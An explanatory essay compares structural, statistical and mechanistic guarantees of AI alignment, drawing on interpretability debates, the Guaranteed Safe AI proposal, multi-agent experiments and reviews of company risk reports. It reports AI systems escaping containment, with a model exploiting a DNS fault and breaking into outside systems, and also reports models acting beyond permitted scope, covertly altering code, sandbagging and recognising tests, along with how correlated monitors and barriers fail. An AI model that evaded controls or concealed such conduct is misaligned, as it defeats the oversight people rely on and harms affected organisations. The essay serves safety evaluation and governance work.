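Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the optimists. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied in a personal capacity in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that he had given up a similar hope. Existing tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, so a failure to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are reliable enough either. He wants developers to use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

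Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a mind, and that nobody should expect to compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to follow. They think years of work on neurons and circuits have produced little of practical use. They recommend starting with large patterns of activation that correspond to things like honesty, as a psychologist studies moods without tracing neurons. They agree with Park that fine detail is the wrong place to start, but unlike Park they would still start inside the network. Their approach fits the evidence from large models fairly well, because the directions that Haseeb and Tahir used to find their attention heads are patterns of this kind.

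The disagreement between Amodei and Nanda is partly about what "reliably" should mean. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's answers misses one deception in ten, and a second monitor that reads the model's activations misses one in five. If they miss cases independently, only one deception in 50 escapes both, so even a rather poor second monitor brings a large improvement. But if the second monitor tends to miss the same cases as the first, the improvement could be small. Developers can measure this overlap on deceptions they have planted, but not on kinds they haven't thought of.

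## What can be guaranteed by how a system is built?

A developer who can't tell from a model's activations whether it is deceptive can still restrict what it can do. Claims based on such restrictions are called structural, and they hold regardless of what the network computes. The restriction may limit permissions (the agent can't edit the tests) or connections (no cable leads to the internet). Structural claims can also be based on incentives, or on a proof about the system surrounding the network. Most structural claims are only that something can't happen. Very few include a number, and the best-known example of one that does comes from biology.

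### Why about half of all births are male

In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why most species produce roughly as many males as females. Every animal born through sexual reproduction has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation must have exactly as many young in total as the females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 400 females, who produce 800 young. The average male has eight and the average female has two, so a parent can expect four times as many grandchildren from a son as from a daughter. Any inherited tendency to have sons will spread until the sexes are equally common. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls.

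Fisher didn't need to know anything about genes or embryos to predict this number. The same reasoning shows when the number should change. In some wasps, brothers compete only with each other to mate with females from the same brood, so a mother gains little from extra sons. William Hamilton calculated in 1967 that if n mothers lay their eggs in one place and the young mate only there, in the simplest case a fraction (n − 1)/2n of the young should be male. That is a quarter for two mothers and close to half for many. Wasps that live like this do produce mostly daughters.

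Such cases are rare because they require an exact accounting rule, like one father per child, something that pushes the system back whenever it departs from the predicted number, and no other pressure strong enough to interfere. An agent's cheating rate meets none of these conditions. Training may push the rate up or down, but nothing forces the number of faked results to equal the number of anything else, and developers keep changing what they reward. Structural arguments about AI therefore usually set limits, such as the 200-step maximum enforced by the counter that ends every run.

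### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for structural guarantees. It argues that testing can't give enough confidence in very capable systems, and compares AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures became rare only once engineers had a better theory.

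The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier must prove that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model, or at least prove an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. In the basic design, no output reaches the world until the verifier has approved it, so it doesn't matter how the network arrived at the output or whether anyone understands the network.

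This may be easier than explaining the network itself. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and the world model needs to contain only the rules. People can trust the proof without understanding it if they trust the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

The paper grades different versions of each part. The weakest world model is a trained simulator that nobody can read. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are stronger, and a simplification proved consistent with the laws of physics is stronger still. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to follow. The same system can use strong models of its sensors and weaker models of the people around it.

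### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a neural network steers a hospital's delivery robot, but a separate controller brakes whenever a sensor detects a person within 3 metres. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches someone. In the world model, the robot travels at up to 2 metres per second, the brakes start to work after a quarter of a second and then slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the sensor detects everyone who comes within range, and people stand still.

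The robot covers 0.5 metres before the brakes take effect and 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking, so whatever the network outputs, the robot stops within 2.5 metres, half a metre short of the person.

Then someone mops the floor, and the brakes become half as effective. The robot now needs 0.5 + 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4.5 metres to stop, so it hits a person three metres away. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies only to a dry floor.

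Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the system will satisfy the specification in reality. Suppose the robot meets 100 people a day and the model is wrong in one meeting out of 10,000. The guaranteed probability is then about 99% for a day, but only about 2.6% for a year. The true probability could be much higher, since people often step aside, but the proof doesn't show that it is. By the rule of three, showing that the model is wrong so rarely would take about 30,000 observed meetings in which every assumption held, so the guarantee is partly statistical.

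Engineers can reduce the problem by checking the assumptions while the system runs. If the robot measures its own braking and finds it weak, it can slow down. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when an assumption fails, because switching off a system can be dangerous, for instance if it is driving a car. They also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, so that the guarantee has to cover fewer steps.

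### Specifying harm and modelling people

The robot's specification leaves a lot out. For example, a robot that parks in front of a fire exit still satisfies it. For a chatbot, the natural requirement would be that it never gives harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler requirement may work well until a capable system optimises for it and finds advice that meets the requirement but still does harm. Developers could try to learn the specification from people's choices instead, but even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several different sets of preferences.

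Dalrymple and colleagues raise these objections themselves. They reply that most other approaches to safety also need a formal objective, that AI can help to write and criticise specifications, and that it is sometimes easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than of its parts. For a self-driving car, for example, "don't hit anything" is much easier to define than "recognise every pedestrian". The first reply is weaker, because a tester who counts harmful answers needs a judge who recognises harm in the cases at hand, whereas a proof needs a definition that holds in every case the system could find.

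People are another difficulty, because a model that predicted them accurately would itself be a very advanced AI. The proposed solution is for the world model to list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and for the proof to hold for all of it. In the corridor, people might walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot takes 2.25 seconds to stop on a dry floor, and in that time a person could walk nearly 3.4 metres towards it, so it has to start braking about 5.9 metres away instead of three. This is safe, but in a busy corridor the robot would hardly move. For an AI that advises a government, the list of things people might do is so long that the verifier might have to reject almost everything.

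Some critics doubt that an accurate enough world model is possible at all, because the world is complicated and often chaotic. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. They add that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require a world that accurate models can describe. But an AI could do harm by finding a single weakness, while a safety guarantee has to account for all of them. An agent can also succeed with a poor model if it keeps correcting its course, as a thermostat does. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The assumptions may still be false, but making them explicit helps when regulators or rival countries have to check a claim.

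By 2026 the verifier had made the most progress, with AI systems now writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. World models are further behind. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), models that are both learned and open to formal proof are still a vision, although the paper cites work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from its environment. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, memory, evaluation of plans or updates to itself.

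Nobody seems to have produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest narrower projects that look more achievable, such as DNA synthesisers that provably will not make certain pathogens, and chips that work only in one place or for a limited time.

### Training without the internet

Companies already use simpler structural limits that come with no proof. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model evaded the controls meant to keep it offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes how the company now contains its models. The details below come from a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

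OpenAI trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary isolates the whole cluster. The models can still practise web tasks on a stored copy of the web, as Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, which is a sensible test because outside access would help an agent with almost any goal.

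If the boundary has no gaps, a model in training can't email anyone or attack another company, however clever it is. But the boundary may have gaps. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task found a fault in the settings of DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Like the proof about the dry floor, the network plan was correct on its own terms but wrong about one detail of the real system.

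The company has also built a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It works on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on researchers including an off switch in their programs. If the central system itself fails, output from research jobs on the most advanced models stops too.

The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. In the September incident, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, the monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm before a pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). So a run could continue for an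 hour after the first detection without breaking any rule, and for longer if the monitors miss the problem, and halting it would not undo what the model had already done.

These limits also don't show what the model would do without them. When training ends, OpenAI's own staff start using the model with access to the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. The structural guarantee covered only the training cluster, so the company then relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

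### The same agents in a different arrangement

Connections also matter when several agents work together, because arranging the same agents differently can change the result. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows this. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and each agent's prompt included a number. In one condition all nine agents saw the same number, and in the other each agent saw a different one. Across 24 groups, both conditions used the same set of prompts.

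With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when their members shared a number and 7.25 when the numbers differed. Yet the agents chose the option called A almost equally often, 160 times out of 216 in the first case and 158 in the second. Probably agents with the same number tended to make the same choice and got in each other's way. Someone who had measured only how often single agents choose A would have predicted no difference between the groups. (The numbers made no difference to the model Haiku, which always chose A.)

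In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine built on the same model. A manager divided the work among eight coders, who couldn't message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000.

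No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 people. Even a program that treated nobody else would cost (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. Because the conflict was built into the task, the researchers could see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

Teams of agents sacrificed patient safety more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the gap on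 another task.

The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

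| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team (percentage points) | The same, after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Most of the benefit of having a safety lead disappears in the last column, which suggests that it came from having someone check the whole program and act on the result. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making every coder more cautious. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were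 told to look for safety problems.

The experiment is good evidence that naming a lead changes results, because the researchers decided which teams got one. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because runs in which an agent tests the program may also differ in other ways, and on the news task the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The experiment tested only Claude models. Naming a lead without providing the document had uneven effects, and Opus 4.6 teams with both still scored eight points lower than a single agent on the news task.

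### When every user has an agent

The agents in those teams had the same employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a team of separate agents with a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared overnight computing time that was too short for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team whose members could send messages and 7% for a team without messages. Larger teams were also more passive. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6.

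Letting agents talk to one another doesn't always help. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, teams that couldn't send messages did as well as or better than teams that could, for every model but one. Those agents could read shared patient notes, which may have been enough. Having a lead agent didn't always help either. An extra agent that directed the others improved results on the computing budget at every team size, but when agents ordered food or booked trips together, letting only a lead complete the order did no better than running the task again.

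A structural check worked better there. In each scenario, one user had made a specific request, such as for only a side dish. Another agent nearly always passed the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed runs with ordering blocked while any message was unread. With Opus 5, the order matched the request in 73% of the repeats with the block, compared with 46% of the repeats without it.

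The block guarantees that the agent has received its messages, whichever model it uses, but not that the agent will act on them. In 27% of these runs, the group still didn't honour the request. A safety lead guarantees nothing, because it is an agent following a prompt and its effectiveness depends on how well the model behaves.

### Several safeguards at once

Since every barrier may have a gap, developers can use several. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022) argues that AI systems and the organisations that build them are complex systems, in which accidents rarely have a single root cause. It concludes that safety researchers should improve many contributing factors, including organisational culture, rather than wait for one airtight solution. OpenAI now follows a similar principle, using alignment training, containment, filters and monitoring as four layers of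 protection. In September the containment failed, but monitoring detected the failure within minutes.

As with a pair of monitors, the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently, a condition that Dalrymple and colleagues also state. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all four will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if something defeats all four at once in one situation out of 100, the combined failure rate is about one in 100, and adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind makes almost no difference.

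The July break-in shows how this can happen. OpenAI used an internal service to fetch software packages. The model wrote files to the service, which let agents that should have been isolated leave messages for one another. It also reached the internet through the service. The separation between agents and the separation from the internet both depended on this one component, though a designer might have counted them as two barriers.

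Safeguards made from language models may share weaknesses too. A monitor trained on much the same text as the agent it watches may accept the same faulty justifications. This could partly explain why the reviewers in the sepsis experiment helped so little, since they were copies of the model whose work they reviewed. Another possible reason is that many of them were instructed to look at only one part of the program. A physically isolated network and a model that reads transcripts are much less likely to fail for the same reason.

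## Which kind of guarantee should an alignment claim offer?

A company that isolates its coding agent from the internet and has a monitor read the transcripts relies on a structural guarantee about what the agent is connected to and a statistical guarantee about how often the monitor catches misconduct. A customer might want a simpler assurance that the agent will not sabotage its user's work, meaning damage it on purpose and hide the damage. If the company gave that assurance, it could mean at least three different things, each requiring different evidence.

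### One claim written three ways

| | Structural | Statistical | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent cannot change the user's saved files, because it works on a copy and only a person can merge its changes | The agent sabotages fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of the kind this user gives it | No input from this user's projects can set off the computation that leads the agent to sabotage |
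| Evidence needed | An inspection of the permissions, and failed attempts to get round them | About 3,000 randomly chosen tasks with no sabotage | A trace of that computation, and a proof that nothing else in the network leads to sabotage |
| Main assumption | The installed system matches its plan | Later tasks resemble the tests, the grader recognises sabotage, and the agent acts the same outside tests | The explanation is complete, and nobody retrains the network |
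| How it fails | The designers overlook a route to the files | The work changes, or the agent recognises tests | Another computation produces the same behaviour |
| What would refute it | The agent changes one saved file | The rate in real use is clearly above one in 1,000 | The agent sabotages one such project |

The structural claim can be true of an agent that does a great deal of harm. If the agent hides a fault in its copy and a reviewer misses the fault and merges the copy, the user's work is damaged even though the agent never touched the saved files. The statistical claim allows some sabotage. Ten cases of sabotage in 10,000 tasks would be compatible with it, while 25 would refute it. Only the mechanistic claim concerns what the agent would do if it had the chance, and nobody can yet support such a claim for a large model.

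The customer's original sentence states no range, so a single case anywhere refutes it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulations in which leading models, acting as agents in high-stakes situations, covertly changed code. A developer could reply that real users' projects don't look like those simulations. That may be true, but the reply is much more convincing if the developer stated the claim's range before seeing the results.

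### What each side gets right

People who want proofs or hard limits usually have catastrophes in mind. Suppose an agent fails once in a million tasks, and its users give it ten million tasks a year. They should expect about ten failures, and the chance of a year without any is less than one in 20,000. They can restore ten spoiled files from backups, but if a failure means that people permanently lose control of an important system, they can't wait for the first one and then improve the agent. When the number of tasks is large, a low failure rate isn't enough to prevent harm like that, so it makes sense to remove the agent's ability to cause it.

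The main objection is that a stated limit may not actually be in force. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Software filters can have similar gaps. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons.

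We also can't tell what an agent was trying to do just from the fact that it broke a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not whether it would have stopped if it had understood that they were real.

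Supporters of measured rates can fairly reply to both of the other camps that their forecasts are regularly checked against real outcomes and corrected. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, for example, its researchers soon learned which of their forecasts had been badly wrong and could look for the cause. Nobody seems to have checked a safety proof or an explanation of a large network's internals against so many real outcomes.

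But a rate depends heavily on which situations people test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of a security test by AISI. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. The actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for hacking were off.

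Anthropic's own search produced a much lower figure of four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth. It then widened the search to the 481 million. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe. In most of the 481 million transcripts, however, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. A customer can't tell from either this figure or the 21% how often the agent will misbehave on the customer's own network. The search also relied on Claude to find misconduct by Claude, so it could have missed anything the model doesn't recognise as misconduct.

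Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to do well on the alignment tests that companies report.

The case for mechanistic guarantees is strongest for an agent that might behave well only when it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish such an agent from an honest one, but the two agents' weights must differ somewhere. The proofs by Gross and colleagues show that understanding a network's weights can support a guarantee, at least for a tiny network.

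For large models, however, explanations are far from complete, and retraining could make them outdated. For now, this research may be most useful for checking the assumptions behind the other two kinds of guarantee. Anthropic did this when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of artificial situations, which didn't require a complete explanation of the model.

### Predictable AI: knowing where a system works

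In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that developers should prioritise predictability over performance. They imagine six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can tell in advance when not to use them. The performance of two others depends on both conditions. The last two fail in no simple pattern, which makes them much less useful despite having the same average.

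They define unpredictability as the error of the best forecaster that someone can afford to build. In its simplest form,

unpredictability = the minimum, over forecasters p̂ in F_b, of the average of S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)

i is the task, s is the AI system and u is the user. V is the validity of the result, meaning any measurable outcome that matters, such as whether the result is correct or safe, and v is its actual value. F_b is the set of forecasters that someone can build with budget b, and S is a scoring rule for which lower is better, such as the Brier score. The full definition also includes the history of the system and its users, and how far ahead the forecast reaches.

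The forecaster only has to predict whether the result will be acceptable, not what the system will write, so this is a pattern prediction. It is also relative to a budget, because someone with more data or computing power may find a pattern that others missed, but no budget removes real chance. If a system succeeds 70% of the time at random, even a perfect forecaster, who predicts 70% each time, will have an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, counting only the squared error in the probability of success.

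A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability can't be the only aim. The paper therefore defines a validity envelope, which is the largest set of situations where

average validity ≥ ω and average forecasting error ≤ σ

The user chooses ω, the minimum acceptable performance, and σ, the maximum acceptable error of the forecasts.

Suppose half of a company's tasks involve small new projects and half involve old payroll software. Agent A succeeds at 98% of the first group and 52% of the second, an average of 75%. Agent B succeeds at 80% of both. B is better on average, but A is more predictable to a forecaster who knows the type of project, with a Brier score of about 0.13 compared with 0.16 for B. If the company sets ω at 0.95 and σ at 0.05, A's envelope includes all the small projects, while B has no envelope unless someone finds another way to distinguish the tasks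 it fails from those it completes. The company might reasonably choose A, use it only on small projects, and have its staff do the payroll work.

This can work with real models. In the paper's experiment, a small forecasting model used features of each task to predict whether versions of GPT-3 would format data correctly. The researchers rejected every task with a predicted chance of success below 1%. That avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, so the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 69%.

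For sabotage, the definition has two weaknesses. First, both of its conditions concern averages, so a largely safe envelope can contain a small dangerous area. Agent A fails at nearly half of payroll tasks, for example, yet they could make up about one in 15 of the tasks in its envelope before its average fell below 95%. A company worried about severe harm should therefore require ω to hold for each kind of task separately. Second, forecasters learn from records of which results were acceptable, and if an agent conceals its sabotage, the records will list the sabotaged tasks as successes.

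### Bounded alignment: almost always acceptable

In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) thinks people should expect less from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means agents that can use their surroundings creatively in almost any situation, including very new ones. He proposes "bounded alignment", by analogy with bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for good enough decisions. The agent's behaviour should be "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" for almost everyone it deals with or affects, which is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

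Minai argues that nothing better is possible even in principle. People disagree about values, so an agent can't satisfy everyone. Nobody can list the situations it will meet, and what it learns from them may change its values. He also sees a conflict between safety and usefulness. A robot in a nursing home has to set its own smaller goals, revise its plans and cope with surprises, and the same abilities would let it deceive or disobey. He doubts that monitoring or studies of a network's internals will keep up with such agents, and thinks factory tests will guarantee little because the agents will keep changing. He proposes building them more like animals and teaching them values in stages from the beginning, as people teach children, instead of correcting a finished model.

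The argument against perfect alignment is persuasive, but it doesn't show that "almost always acceptable" is good enough. If an agent behaves acceptably 99.999% of the time, a billion uses will produce 10,000 unacceptable acts, and the definition doesn't distinguish between a rude reply and a lethal one. A million copies of one agent may also all make the same mistake on the same day. Bounded alignment is tolerable in people partly because each person can be in only one place at a time, and because locks, courts and colleagues limit the damage.

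Minai's doubts about control also mostly concern independent agents that roam the world and learn continually. Companies today run their most capable models on their own servers and can halt them there. Until that changes, bounded alignment is best read as an incomplete statistical guarantee. Someone still has to specify how often "almost always" is, which acts it covers, and who has to put up with the exceptions.

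### Safety cases and shared assumptions

A safety case lets a developer combine several kinds of evidence. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "it is acceptably safe to use this model inside the company", breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For an AI system, the smaller claims generally concern whether the model could do damage, whether it would try, and whether anything would stop it.

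The effect of a shared assumption depends on how the smaller claims fit together. Suppose the main claim needs five smaller claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that either all are true or none is, the chance rises to 95%.

When a developer offers several separate reasons for the same conclusion, they give much less assurance if one mistake could undermine them all. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal. Three investigations find nothing, and each had a one in four chance of missing such a goal. If their mistakes are independent, all three would miss it only once in 64 cases, and the reader's estimate should fall to about 0.4%. But if whatever hides the goal from one investigation hides it from all three, the second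 and third add no evidence, so the estimate should fall only to about 6%. The reader can't tell from the three clean results alone which case applies.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its models have pervasive, severe misalignment that nobody knows about. It supports this with four arguments. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on the company's alignment assessment, suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, based on experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and on an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four, which is reasonable only if they are at least partly independent.

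Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, the alignment assessment is weaker evidence than it looks, and experience with earlier models probably is too, because Anthropic would have judged many of those models by similar tests. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this can hardly count as independent evidence when the question is whether Claude can be trusted.

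### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The report covers models that Anthropic had by 15 July 2026, including an internal-only model slightly more capable than Mythos 5. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. This is somewhat less reassuring than the company's assessment in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

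The 2026 argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Three concern known and unknown misalignment, and two concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough of the possible threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

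Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

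Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes, which did not affect the conclusions.

People can agree that a model is safe for different reasons, and those reasons have different implications for later models. If a model is safe because its aims match its developers', a more capable version with the same aims may also be safe. If it is safe because it can't yet cause a catastrophe, that reassurance may not apply to the next model. The report doesn't cover Opus 5, for instance, which Anthropic released after the July cut-off.

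Limited capability works like a structural limit, since a model that can't do something won't do it whatever its goals are. But the evidence for limited capability comes from tests, so the claim is statistical. Like alignment tests, these tests assume that the model isn't hiding anything, and a model that recognises a test could hide its abilities as well as its intentions. Hiding abilities is probably harder, because staff and customers try to get a model's best work out of it every day, and it would have to underperform for them as well as for the testers. That is a good reason to put more weight on limited capability for now, as METR did.

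METR has since raised a similar concern about a different risk, that AI will dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

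Even with more access, a claim of "low risk" would be very hard to refute. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be a 90% chance of a year without one. Cotra complains that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Many of the smaller claims in a safety case could take that form. For example, a company could state that its monitor catches at least 90% of the sabotage that an outside group plants in its transcripts, and then let the group test that claim.

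### Matching the guarantee to the harm

When a failure is mild and easy to undo, a measured failure rate is usually enough. A company whose agent tidies draft code can keep every earlier version, count the bad changes and decide whether the agent saves more time than it wastes. Proving anything about the network would not be worth the effort.

Irreversible harm has to be stopped before it happens. Anthropic's report distinguishes measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes, from monitoring that examines transcripts afterwards. Only blocking can prevent an agent from publishing a dangerous formula or deleting the last copy of a database. The report sensibly considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, but it rates catastrophic harm from most threats of either kind as "likely to be mitigated". That rating should be much less reassuring for an irreversible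 threat, since nobody can undo the harm if the safeguards fail.

Undoing harm also depends on noticing it. One threat in the report is diffuse sandbagging, where a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Each faulty file may be easy to replace. But if an agent has been adding small faults for six months, and each looks like an ordinary mistake, nobody will know that files need replacing, or which ones. Permissions don't help much, because the agent is allowed to write the files. The company needs a baseline, such as how often the same model makes mistakes when it has no plausible motive to sandbag, or how often a different model makes them on the same tasks. Even partial evidence from inside the network could also be valuable if it distinguished deliberate mistakes from honest ones.

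Measured rates are less useful in newer settings, so hard limits should come first and be relaxed gradually as records accumulate. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo did this. Its first deployments had safety drivers and stayed inside a marked area of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out on a grid and the weather was reliably sunny. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

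A company could introduce a coding agent in the same way. At first a person reviews every change, and after 3,000 changes without sabotage the company can put the rate of sabotage below one in 1,000. That estimate covers only an agent whose work somebody was about to check, so it may not hold if the company drops the reviews and the agent knows nobody will check. The company could instead let the agent merge a random tenth of its changes without prior review, without telling it which, and inspect those changes afterwards while the company can still undo them.
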